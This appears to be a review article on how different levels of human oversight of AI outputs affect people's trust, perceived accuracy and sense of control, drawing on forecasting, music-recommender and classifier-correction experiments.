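# Levels of human oversight in AI-assisted professional work and their effects on trust, perceived accuracy and sense of control

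## Oversight levels, trust, perceived accuracy and sense of control

Human oversight of AI is the practice of having a person inspect, change, approve or reject what an AI system produces before it takes effect. Engineers call this arrangement human-in-the-loop. Examples include a doctor correcting a machine-written reply before it goes to a patient and an analyst approving a program's plan before the program runs. These examples differ in oversight level, which is how much of the system's work the person may inspect and change. Researchers have varied that level to test how it affects people's trust in the system, how accurate they think it is, and how much control they feel over the result. How people feel about a system often does not match how well they catch its errors, so researchers need separate terms for the two.

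Concern about people relying too much or too little on automation predates language models. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines, opens with accidents in which crews failed to intervene when they should have. In one, the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Such overreliance is usually called misuse. The opposite failure is called disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

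### One report, from search to signature

An analyst at an insurance regulator might use an AI system to help her write a ten-page report on flood cover from 200 documents.

The work starts with retrieval. A typical system splits the documents into passages of a few hundred words, scores each one against her request and returns the best matches, say forty. She can intervene by rewording the request, adding a document or excluding a folder. This stage is hard to oversee because its typical error is leaving something out. If the search misses the one actuarial table that contradicts the other documents, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

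The next step is selecting passages. The system can do this itself, or the analyst can do it through chunk selection, choosing which of the forty passages the system may use before it writes. She can discard a tariff that a later one replaced, but she cannot yet see how the model will use the passages she keeps.

The language model drafts the text by turning the passages into prose. Some systems write an outline first and wait for approval, and some let the user interrupt halfway and redirect them. Drafting can introduce errors that were in none of the sources. For example, the draft may say that premiums will rise when the document says only that they may, or it may merge the figures for two regions.

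Summary editing means changing a summary after the model has generated it. If the model has turned "may" in the source into "will", the user can change it back, but only if she remembers the source or looks it up, since the sentence reads equally well either way.

In a full final review, she checks the whole output against its sources before she accepts it, which for ten pages could mean tracing a hundred claims. She can then sign the report, send it back or discard it. She still won't find the missing actuarial table if she checks the draft only against the passages the system retrieved.

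An analyst's early choices affect everything that follows, but she makes them before she can see their consequences. Later, she can correct an error she can see but may not fix its cause, so the same error could recur in the next report.

### What "level of oversight" runs together

"More oversight" can mean different things. In the flood report, it could mean that the analyst steps in at more stages, steps in at a different stage, or acts on smaller units. The size of the unit is called the intervention granularity, and it ranges from a passage or a sentence through a step or a plan to the whole document. Smaller units give her more chances to catch problems but also more work, since she may have to give a hundred small approvals instead of one signature.

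The ways a professional can intervene matter separately. She may choose among the system's suggestions, edit the text herself, veto it, or instruct the system to try again. These options differ in who makes the correction. An edit takes effect exactly as she types it, while an instruction goes back through the model, which may follow it only partly or damage a neighbouring sentence. A veto removes an error without supplying a correction.

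Finally, human intervention may be optional or required. In *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 134 studies, Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) describe this as the most common distinction in the field. A system with a human in the loop needs the person's participation or authorisation to function, while a human on the loop monitors the system and may intervene. However, the review also uses "human-in-the-loop" more broadly, for any design in which human input has an operational effect. This broader sense suits most of the experiments better, because many of them let participants change an output without requiring them to.

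Lazaros and colleagues sort systems by the placement of the person in the loop, the granularity of the interaction and its timing. Their reason is that systems under the same label can differ in workload, in tolerance for delay and in what the oversight costs. Research on summarisation has its own list of five ways to work with AI on text. For experiments on what users feel, the power a person holds deserves a column of its own, as some ordinary arrangements for the flood report make plain:

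| Arrangement | Stage | Unit | Power | Stepping in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticking the passages the model may use | Selection | Passage | Choose | Required, if the system waits for the ticks |
| Approving an outline before the model writes | Drafting | Plan | Veto | Required |
| Correcting the wording of a summary | Editing | Word or sentence | Edit | Optional |
| Telling the model to add a caveat to a section | Editing | Section | Instruct | Optional |
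| Signing off the finished report | Final review | Whole document | Veto | Required |

People who tick passages and people who correct the wording differ in the stage, unit and power of their oversight, and possibly in their obligation. If an experiment compares these groups and one ends up trusting the system more, we cannot tell from the comparison alone which difference caused it.

### The levels of automation

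The practice of describing automation in levels goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, particularly their manipulators and sensors. Its ten-level scale of automation became the standard one. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without the person. The middle levels are the most relevant to oversight. At one of them the computer carries out its choice only if the person approves, and at the next it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. The person has a veto at both levels, but doing nothing blocks the choice at the first and allows it at the second, which matters because busy people fairly often do nothing.

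A single scale of automation makes it look as though more automation always means less human control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made the scale more flexible by considering which functions to automate as well as how far. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, list the four functions as information acquisition, information analysis, decision making and action execution, and note that one system may automate them to different degrees. In the flood report, the search could be fully automatic while the analyst decides what to recommend. The scale still doesn't capture cases where automation and human control are both high, as when a system drafts all ten pages unaided but leaves every sentence open to editing.

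Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, an analyst who no longer writes the first draft now checks it instead, and she may be better or worse at checking than she was at writing.

The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, requires high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

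### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Both conditions matter. The analyst would have little need to trust the system if she could verify every sentence without effort, and she would have nothing to lose by misjudging it if nothing depended on the report.

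Reliance is whether a professional accepts, changes or rejects the system's output. Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a chain from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the system form an attitude, the attitude inclines the person to an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain and reliance is the behaviour. Factors such as workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the system affect whether trust leads to reliance. An analyst with an hour to her deadline may accept a draft she does not trust, while another who fully trusts the system may write the page herself because that is quicker than explaining what she wants.

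Some researchers define trust as an intention rather than an attitude. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In 2004, Lee and See called this the most widely accepted definition. *Trust Us*, a paper that proposes a simple model of trust in AI, describes this definition and Lee and See's own as the two most cited in the field, and combines them. In its model, people weigh trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, and the result is trust as an intention. The distinction matters for oversight because a button that undoes mistakes lowers the risk of using a system, so it can make people more willing to use the system without changing their opinion of it.

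The way trust is measured can also blur the distinction between trust and reliance. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, but Li and colleagues also list agreement rates, delegation and decision time among the methods in use, on the principle that people who trust a system follow it more and watch it less. These methods record reliance, and they are risky substitutes for measuring trust in a study of oversight because the oversight arrangement determines how much a person can change. For example, someone who cannot edit the text will be recorded as agreeing with it whether or not they trust the system.

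### Perceived accuracy, calibration and sense of control

Perceived accuracy is the user's own estimate of how often something is right, and researchers need to specify whether they mean the system's raw output or the corrected result. Suppose the draft on flood cover contains 40 factual statements, of which 34 agree with the sources, so the raw output is 85 per cent accurate. The analyst corrects four of the six errors, misses two, and introduces an error into one statement that was right. The report she signs has 37 correct statements, or 92.5 per cent. If a researcher then asks her how accurate "it" was and she answers 93 per cent, her estimate is almost perfect for the corrected report but eight points too high for the system, and it could lead her to check the next draft less carefully than she should. This gap between output and result arises whenever people can make changes, and nobody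 can interpret their answers unless the question specifies which of the two they are rating.

Calibration is the match between what people think of a system and what it can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capability overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which may lead to disuse. Perceived accuracy is easier to calibrate than trust because the estimate and the measured accuracy are both percentages, whereas a score of five on a seven-point trust scale does not correspond to any particular accuracy rate. Overreliance is the act of accepting wrong output, and someone whose trust is well calibrated can still do it if they have no time to check.

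Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and functional specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. A user's trust has poor resolution if they trust a system that is right 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions of the system instead of the whole. The stage at which a person intervenes probably matters a good deal for functional specificity, because it determines which function they observe. For example, an analyst who picks passages sees how well the search performs but not how faithfully the model paraphrases.

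Sense of control is the feeling of being able to determine the result. Actual influence is the difference a person's actions make to the result, which an experimenter can estimate by running the system with and without those actions. Suppose an analyst spends twenty minutes choosing twelve passages for a report, and the system would have chosen eleven of them on its own. She has good reason to feel in control, but she has changed almost nothing. A short instruction to leave out commercial property, by contrast, could remove half the report. Her influence can also make the report worse, if she removes an important passage.

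Designers tend to aim for more user control. *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025) surveys recent methods and proposes seven design paradigms for giving end users more control over properties such as a language model's accuracy, transparency and privacy. One could reasonably predict either that such control makes people trust the model more or that it doesn't.

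### Two expectations about control

Control may raise trust because it lets people fix errors. If the analyst can repair a mistake in ten seconds, an imperfect system becomes worth using. Her sense of control should rise, and she should rate the corrected report as more accurate, though her rating of the raw draft need not change. The effect also depends on the repair working. If she tells the system to restore "may" and the next version still uses "will", she has a new reason to doubt the system.

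The rival expectation is that control lowers trust because people notice errors. People who correct a text read it closely and find faults that a casual reader would miss. Each correction is a small piece of evidence against the system, while correct sentences require no action and are easy to forget. The perceived accuracy of the raw output should therefore fall, perhaps below its true accuracy. This effect depends on the system making errors, since close reading of nearly flawless output would mostly turn up correct sentences and should reassure the reader.

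The two expectations are partly compatible, because one concerns perceived accuracy and the other concerns sense of control. After a morning of correcting the drafting model, an analyst may consider it less accurate but be more willing to use it tomorrow because she knows she can fix its mistakes. If a study's only question is whether she "trusts the system", it may record a rise, a fall or no change, depending on whether she is thinking of the model's accuracy or her willingness to use it. Higher trust is also not necessarily better. If she first believed that the system was right 95 per cent of the time and correcting it lowered her estimate to 85, her trust has probably fallen, but her estimate is now accurate.

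## Adjusting a model's forecasts and recommendations

Some of the most informative experiments on control use the simplest possible output, a number that a person can raise or lower. They grew out of research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term in *Algorithm Aversion*. The aversion was strongest in people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes, even if they had also seen it beat the human, because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts.

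### The student-score experiments

Participants predicted the percentile scores of 20 real American high-school students on a standardised maths test. For each student, they saw nine facts, such as favourite subject and the family's socio-economic status. A statistical model had made forecasts from the same facts, and the researchers told participants that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

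The first experiment tested 288 people in a university laboratory. They earned a $5 bonus if their forecasts were within five percentiles of the truth on average, and the bonus fell by $1 for each further five percentiles of error. Three of the four groups had to choose at the start between using the model and relying entirely on their own forecasts. Among those who chose the model, one group could not change its forecasts, another could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and the third could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. People who turned the model down never saw its forecasts. The fourth group did not have to choose. They saw every forecast from the model and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

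In the second experiment, 816 people did the same task online for a bonus of up to 50 cents. The experiment varied how far they could adjust each forecast.

| Permitted change | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any amount, on 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |

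In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more than people who could not. They did better because more of them used the model instead of relying on their own forecasts, not because their adjustments were especially good. In the second round of a third experiment, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for people who used the model unchanged and 17.9 for people who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles. If we apply those errors to the shares of people who chose each method in the online experiment, the average error is about 21.5 percentiles when nobody can adjust the model and 19.8 when everybody can adjust it by up to 10. This calculation is rough because people in that round had picked their own method, but it shows how adjustment can help a group without improving the model's forecasts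 much.

### Narrow and wide adjustments

Allowing larger adjustments had no detectable effect on how many people chose the model. The shares of 68, 71 and 71 per cent did not differ significantly, although the widest allowance was five times the narrowest. With about 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the three-point gap is roughly nine points either way, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from wider adjustment. That benefit would still be small next to the rise from 47 to 68 per cent when people were allowed to adjust by two percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues also point out that they tested only allowances from 2 to 10 percentiles. Fewer people might choose the model if they could adjust by only one percentile, and more might if they could adjust by 20.

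More freedom to adjust the model also made the forecasts worse. In the third experiment's second round, people who chose to adjust the model without limit changed its forecasts by 7.7 percentiles on average, and their final forecasts were off by 20.3 percentiles, compared with 17.9 for those who chose the version with a 10-percentile limit. The researchers randomly assigned which of the two versions each person could choose, and the groups offered the limited version did better overall, so the evidence does not rest only on people's own choices. In the first round, when people could not choose their method, those with a limit were about as satisfied as those without one.

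This evidence on intervention granularity covers the size of a change, not the size of the unit being changed, because everyone acted on single forecasts. The advantage of a tight limit also depends on people knowing no more than the model does. A sales manager who has heard that a competitor is about to close may need to make a large correction, which a tight limit would prevent. None of the three experiments recruited professional forecasters.

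### Satisfaction and belief in the model

The third experiment, with 818 people online, tested what happens after people have used the model for a while. Participants made ten forecasts using one of three assigned methods: the model unchanged, the model with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles, or the model with free adjustment. People who could adjust the forecasts were clearly more satisfied with their method, but not significantly more confident that it had performed well.

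Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 per cent chose to use it without changes, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been required to use it unchanged. Those who had been able to adjust the model also had more confidence in it relative to themselves, and estimated its error more favourably relative to their own.

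People who had some control over the forecasts compared the model with themselves more favourably than people who had used it unchanged, but this may reflect a lower opinion of themselves. They had made forecasts in the first round and found out how hard the task is, whereas the people who used the model unchanged had made none and so had received no feedback on their own performance. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that the missing feedback may have contributed to the difference in choices. In the first two experiments, where everybody entered 20 forecasts, permission to adjust raised reliance on the model by more than 20 percentage points in one and more than 40 in the other, but made no notable difference to people's confidence in the model or their estimates of its error. However, the researchers had told everyone the model's average error, which left less room for opinions to differ.

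Correcting a system's objective errors can have the opposite effect. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), such corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy.

### Why two percentiles might be enough

Comparing different adjustment limits counts against error correction as the main reason people want to adjust a model. If it were the main reason, more people should have chosen the model as the limit increased. A two-percentile change could at best reduce an average error from 17.5 to 15.5, which was worth at most ten cents under the online payment rule. People allowed to make that change moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. Still, they may have overestimated how much a small correction would help, so the comparison doesn't rule out error correction as the main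 motive.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but care much less about how much. This fits the finding that similar shares of people chose the model regardless of how much they could adjust it. However, the researchers inferred this from people's choices and did not ask how much control they felt. To isolate the feeling of control, they would have needed a group whose adjustments did not change the forecasts.

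Responsibility is another possible explanation. People who have changed a forecast may regard it as their own, and may accept its errors more easily than those of a model they could not adjust. The experiments cannot separate this from a feeling of control, because permission to adjust changes both. All participants also faced the same stakes, since they risked their own bonus and did not have to justify a forecast to an employer or a student.

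Whatever motivates people to use forecasts they can adjust, it does not seem specific to machines. In an additional experiment, some participants could use an earlier participant's forecasts instead of the model's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who used the person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent, and the share who used the model's from 46 to 69 per cent.

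### Replications and a partial contrast

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the comparison with a different task in a preregistered experiment. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, and could use a model that was off by about 80 bikes on average. When people could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9 per cent chose to use it, compared with 51.1 per cent when they could not adjust them. Average error fell from 128 bikes to 110.

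A group with unlimited freedom to adjust the forecasts had an average error of 100, not significantly different from the bounded group's 110. This is a weak test of whether the width of the limits matters, because everyone in the unlimited group saw the model's predictions, while about a quarter of the bounded group had declined the model and worked without it. Bohlen and colleagues also showed half the participants charts of how the model weighted each factor. The charts barely affected uptake of the model, which was 64 per cent with them and 60 per cent without, though the sample was too small to detect a slight benefit.

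When people intervene seems to matter too. Another replication, in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, compared influence over an algorithm's output with influence over its input. Letting people change the output reduced aversion significantly, whereas giving them a say in the algorithm's design had only a limited effect. Still, letting forecasters choose the model and its settings can make them more satisfied and less inclined to adjust the results afterwards, according to the review *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024).

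Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a smaller effect of allowing adjustments in the student-score task. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, chose between advice from the model and advice from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they could not adjust the advice, and only seven percentage points more often when they could. Because participants could not choose to forecast alone, the smaller effect is not a failed replication. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* documents that some researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option. By that definition, this experiment could not have shown algorithm aversion.

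Letting people adjust forecasts also made them more confident and slightly less accurate. Their confidence in the forecasts they submitted rose from 41 to 48 on a 100-point scale, while their average error grew from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. In the original experiments, being allowed to adjust led people away from their own poor forecasts. Here it led them from one adviser to another of equal quality, so switching brought no gain to offset the errors their adjustments added.

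Sele and Chugunova also checked whether participants adjusted the forecasts that most needed it. Participants adjusted 60 per cent of the forecasts with the largest errors, those off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64 per cent of the rest. They also made smaller adjustments to the badly wrong forecasts than to the others. One likely reason is that they had the same nine facts about each student as the model, so a profile that led the model to a wrong forecast would mislead them as well.

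### Control levels in music recommenders

Adjusting a forecast with a few clicks takes almost no effort, but richer forms of control take more. *How Do Different Levels of User Control Affect Cognitive Load and Acceptance* (Jin, Cardoso and Verbert, 2017) measured that effort in a system that recommends songs. Ninety Spotify users each tried three levels of control, each adding to the one before. At the lowest level they could sort and rate the recommended songs. At the middle level they could also choose which artists, tracks or genres the system worked from, and at the highest they could also change the weight given to each of these. After each task they completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on workload, and rated the resulting songs. The experiment used three recommendation algorithms, so the results below are given as ranges.

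| Available controls | Mental effort, 0 to 100 | Acceptance, from ratings of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort and rate songs | 30–34 | 2.1–2.6 |
| Also choose the source data | 39–46 | 2.9–3.2 |
| Also set the weights | 50–57 | 3.3–3.5 |

Both effort and acceptance rose with control, although the increase from the middle to the highest level of control was not significant for one of the algorithms. Unlike sorting the list, changing the source data produces different songs, so acceptance may have risen because those songs suited people better rather than because people felt in control.

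When all three levels were available, people used the demanding controls, the weights, for only 12 to 21 per cent of interactions. Jin and colleagues suggest that it is experienced users who want such controls, because 91 per cent of the people who liked them had experience with recommender systems. This is weak evidence, since 87 per cent of all participants were familiar with such systems.

Because each level included the ones below it, the experiment could not show which control caused the effort. In *Effects of Personal Characteristics on Music Recommender Systems with Different Levels*, Jin, Tintarev and Verbert (2018) tested every combination of three controls by giving each of 240 people one of eight interfaces. The basic control, which this time let users remove songs as well as reorder them, required the least effort of the three. Choosing the source data and setting the weights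 each increased effort, but people who had both of these controls reported less effort than people who had only one of them. Acceptance was highest with all three controls, which did not significantly increase effort.

So more control does not always mean more work, perhaps because some controls are easier to use together. This is hard to settle because each interface had only 30 users, and all eight displayed every control with the unavailable ones greyed out, so people with one control could see what they were missing. The paper is also inconsistent about single controls. Its statistical analysis links the source-data and weight controls, used alone, to lower acceptance, but according to its conclusion, the interface with no controls had the lowest acceptance.

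Knowledge of the subject had mixed effects. Jin and colleagues found that musically sophisticated people thought the recommendations were better, which increased acceptance, but also found it harder to choose, which reduced it. Musical sophistication also influenced acceptance in the three experiments of the later *Effects of personal characteristics in control-oriented user interfaces for music recommender systems*.

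### What a forecast lacks

A person can adjust a numerical forecast without reading anything or knowing what is wrong with it. An analyst who thinks a forecast of 400 flood claims looks high can quickly change it to 380, and this improves the forecast if the true figure is closer to 380 than to 400. She cannot correct a written report this way, because even changing "will" back to "may" requires reading the sentence and checking its source.

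It is also unclear how to limit the size of her edits. In the student-score experiments, a cap of 10 percentiles kept people's forecasts close to those of a model that was usually better than they were, but a cap of ten words per page would not keep a report close to the model's version, since deleting the word "not" can reverse a recommendation. The experiments therefore support the claim that a little control makes people more willing to use a model, but participants had to read almost nothing to exercise that control.

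## Correcting a classifier's mistakes

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, for example by marking which photographs contain a face. People often correct a classifier to train it, so any benefit comes later and may go to someone else. In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, people adjusted numbers that their own bonus depended on. Classifiers are well suited to testing whether control lowers trust by drawing attention to errors, because participants have to find mistakes but gain little from fixing them.

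In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that correcting a system's errors lowered trust in it. Participants looked at photographs in which a system had put boxes around human faces. Some only answered whether the system had got each photograph right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy improved, worsened or stayed the same over three rounds.

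The researchers also told the two groups different things about how their work would be used. Those who redrew boxes were told that the system would learn from their corrections, and the others that their answers would go to researchers for quality control. Either the redrawing or the belief that the system was learning could therefore have lowered trust. In July 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues released an extension with three experiments, the first of which separated the two.

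### A system that only appears to learn

In all three experiments the system was right 80 per cent of the time in every round, whatever participants did. The researchers told some participants that the system was updating between rounds and made them wait 45 seconds each time, but the system did not change.

Honeycutt and colleagues had a good reason to pretend that the system learned from corrections. If it really had learned, people who gave richer corrections would soon have been using a better system, and they might have trusted it more because of its quality rather than because they had given feedback. People would also have seen different outputs, making their estimates of accuracy hard to compare. The researchers point out that earlier studies in which users preferred systems they could control often had this problem.

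If an experiment only pretends to update the classifier, people may notice that their corrections change nothing. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people lost trust when someone asked for their input and then ignored it. A fake update could therefore cause distrust that a system that really learned would not.

The first experiment used the face detector again, and its analysis covered 107 people recruited online. It combined each of two kinds of feedback (answering yes or no, or redrawing boxes) with each of two explanations of what would happen to the feedback. Each round had 30 photographs, six of them with errors.

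The other two experiments used a text classifier that labelled passages as coming from either a history or a computer science textbook and displayed the five words that had contributed most to each decision. One group reviewed the results for the researchers but gave the system no feedback. A second group corrected the labels, and a third corrected the labels and revised the list of key words. Each round had 15 passages, three of them misclassified. The researchers analysed data from 144 online workers in one text experiment and 94 students in the other.

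### The effect of redrawing boxes

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan analysed data from 153 people in 2020. The table compares their results with those of the face experiment in the extension. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, so a higher F is harder to attribute to chance. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05, where p is the probability of a difference at least that large when there is no real effect. The effect size is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that is associated with the type of feedback.

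| Effect of redrawing boxes rather than answering yes or no | 2020 experiment | Face experiment in the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | Lower: F(1, 147) = 6.99, effect size 0.035 | Not significant: F(1, 103) = 3.71, reported p = 0.050 |
| Trust | Lower: F(1, 147) = 7.61, effect size 0.049 | Not significant |
| Perceived change in the system over the rounds | Not significant | More negative: F(1, 103) = 3.95, p < 0.050, effect size 0.037 |

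Neither effect from the 2020 experiment was significant in the extension. Feedback type had only one significant effect in the extension, which the 2020 experiment had not found.

The reversal is smaller than it looks, because F values of 3.71 and 3.95 are almost equally strong evidence but fall on either side of the conventional 0.05 threshold. (With this many people, an F of 3.71 gives a p of about 0.057, slightly higher than the printed 0.050.) A smaller sample also tends to give a smaller F. The 2020 effect on perceived accuracy would have produced an F of about 4.9 with the extension's sample size, so the extension is compatible with a real but somewhat smaller effect. By the same reasoning, the result for perceived change deserves little weight. Testing feedback type, the explanation given and their interaction on three measures makes nine tests, and one could easily fall just below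 0.05 by chance.

In the extension's abstract, however, Honeycutt and colleagues write that correcting objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved in response to their feedback". The extension's three experiments could not have shown that improvement made no difference, because none of them varied the system's accuracy. The same wording appears in the abstract of the 2020 paper, whose experiment did vary it. In the extension's introduction, Honeycutt and colleagues also call the difference in perceived accuracy significant, which contradicts their results. The abstract's claim therefore rests on the 2020 experiment.

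The extension is also not an independent replication, because the data for two of the four groups in the face experiment came from 2020: the people who answered yes or no and expected no update, and the people who redrew boxes and expected one. Honeycutt and colleagues collected new data only for the other two combinations, so about half the evidence on feedback type comes from people who had already contributed to the original finding. The paper does not report a comparison between the two new groups, which would have been a fresh test, though a small one and with the expectations about updates swapped.

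There is also some doubt about what the trust score measured. It combined agreement with three statements: that the system performs reliably, that its outputs are as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow what it does. The first two are close to questions about accuracy, and none is about whether the person would use the system. The experiments did not measure sense of control.

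### No detectable effect in the text experiments

Feedback had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or trust in either text experiment. For perceived accuracy, the results were F(2, 137) = 0.951, p = 0.389 among the online workers and F(2, 91) = 0.871, p = 0.422 among the students. For trust, they were F(2, 141) = 0.846, p = 0.431 among the online workers and F(2, 101) = 1.509, p = 0.226 among the students. Feedback also made no significant difference to how relevant people found the system's key words.

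Two of these figures do not match the sample sizes. With three groups, the second number in the brackets should be three less than the number of people analysed. The online workers' result for perceived accuracy therefore implies 140 people rather than 144, perhaps because a few estimates were missing. The students' trust result implies 104 people rather than 94, so it may include the ten people the researchers removed for failing a quality check.

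Each text experiment split 94 to 144 people across three groups, so it could have missed a modest effect. The text experiments also don't repeat the one comparison that was significant for faces, because the paper reports no ratings of perceived change for text. Perceived accuracy and trust can be compared across the tasks, and feedback type had no significant effect on either in any of the three experiments. The contrast between faces and text that Honeycutt and colleagues try to explain therefore depends heavily on the 2020 results.

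### Telling people that the system learns

In the face experiment, telling people that the system would use their feedback did not significantly affect perceived accuracy (F(1, 103) = 0.17, p = 0.676), trust or perceived change. Redrawing the boxes is therefore a more likely cause of the 2020 result than believing that the system would use the feedback.

The belief was fairly weak, however. People who had heard about the updates gave the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" an average rating of 4.71 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. The standard deviation was 1.56, so many of them probably doubted it. A stronger belief, or a system that visibly changed after each correction, might have had an effect.

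Reusing the 2020 groups also makes the paper's finding of no interaction hard to interpret. If redrawing lowered trust only when people thought the system was learning, detecting this would require comparing the two old groups with the two new ones. Any difference between the people recruited in 2020 and those recruited later could hide such an effect or produce a false one. The comparison between yes-or-no answers and redrawing is little affected, since each side contains one old group and one new one.

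The text experiments offer some indirect evidence. People in the no-feedback group also judged whether each classification was right, and when there are only two possible labels, rejecting one amounts to choosing the other. The main difference between them and the people who corrected labels was therefore what the researchers told them about how their answers would be used, and this again had no detectable effect.

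### Estimates that drifted while accuracy stayed the same

People estimated the system's accuracy after every round. Their estimates changed significantly in all three experiments, though the true figure was always 80 per cent.

| Experiment | Perceived accuracy over the rounds | Test | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, online workers | Lower in round 3 than in round 1 | F(2, 206) = 11.88, p < 0.001 | 0.022 |
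| Text, online workers, same order for everyone | Higher in each round | F(2, 274) = 99.328, p < 0.001 | 0.166 |
| Text, students, order of rounds varied | Higher in round 3 than in round 1 | F(2, 182) = 14.194, p < 0.001 | 0.045 |

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people's distrust grows with every error they see because a missed face is obviously wrong. They suggest that with text, people gradually came to accept the system's reasoning as they compared its key words with their own.

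Either drift could improve or worsen calibration, depending on where people started. The reported tests compare groups and rounds with one another, not with the system's true accuracy of 80 per cent, so they can't show by themselves that people underrated it.

Giving feedback does not seem to have caused the drift in estimates, because the type of feedback did not significantly change it. Estimates fell among people who only answered yes or no about faces, and they rose among people who gave the text classifier no feedback and had no reason to expect an update.

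Fatigue is another possible explanation. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) had people check AI-written descriptions of short videos. Performance dropped as people became bored or tired, according to the University of Florida's summary of the study, *Keeping humans in the loop* (2026). But fatigue alone cannot explain why estimates drifted in opposite directions. They rose in the text experiments, which took 19 and 24 minutes, not in the face experiment, which took about 11.

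The order of the passages probably explains part of the rise. In the experiment with online workers, everyone saw the same passages in the same order, so the later rounds may have looked easier or contained more forgivable errors. When the researchers varied the order, the effect size fell from 0.166 to 0.045. They had also switched from online workers to computer science students, so the order may not account for the whole drop.

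The questions also differed. In the face experiment, people estimated how accurate the system had been in the round they had just finished. In the text experiments, they estimated how likely it was to classify a passage correctly, so their answers could include improvement they expected. A similar experiment with emails found that people commonly expect a system to improve even when they have given it no feedback.

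### Whether corrected errors are more memorable

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the effect of redrawing boxes to memory. Fixing an error takes longer than noticing it, so the person remembers it better. When she then estimates the system's accuracy, she recalls the errors more easily than the many correct results that needed no work. This explanation is plausible and would apply to much professional editing. It could also explain why two people who spotted the same errors might give different estimates.

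None of the experiments tested memory, however. A direct test would show people some of the photographs again and ask which the system had got wrong. If the explanation is right, people who redrew boxes should recall more errors, and those who recall more errors should give lower estimates. Such tests are practical after AI-assisted work. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people remembered if an idea had come from them or from an AI system. They were right 92.4 per cent of the time when they had worked without AI, compared with 37.7 per cent when AI had helped with the idea but not with developing it.

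Honeycutt and colleagues distinguish between objective and subjective feedback to explain why they found no such effect for text. A face has one correct location, so redrawing the box around it means fixing a faulty system's mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a history passage, so revising the list may feel more like adapting the system to their own way of thinking. The same distinction might explain why people like adjustable recommenders, where corrections express their tastes.

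The text task was only partly subjective, though. Every passage came from either a history or a computer science book, so the people who corrected labels were fixing objective errors. If fixing such errors were enough to lower perceived accuracy, this group should have given lower estimates than the group without feedback, but it did not. This is a weak test, because changing a label takes hardly any more work than marking it as wrong, so the corrected errors would not have been much more memorable.

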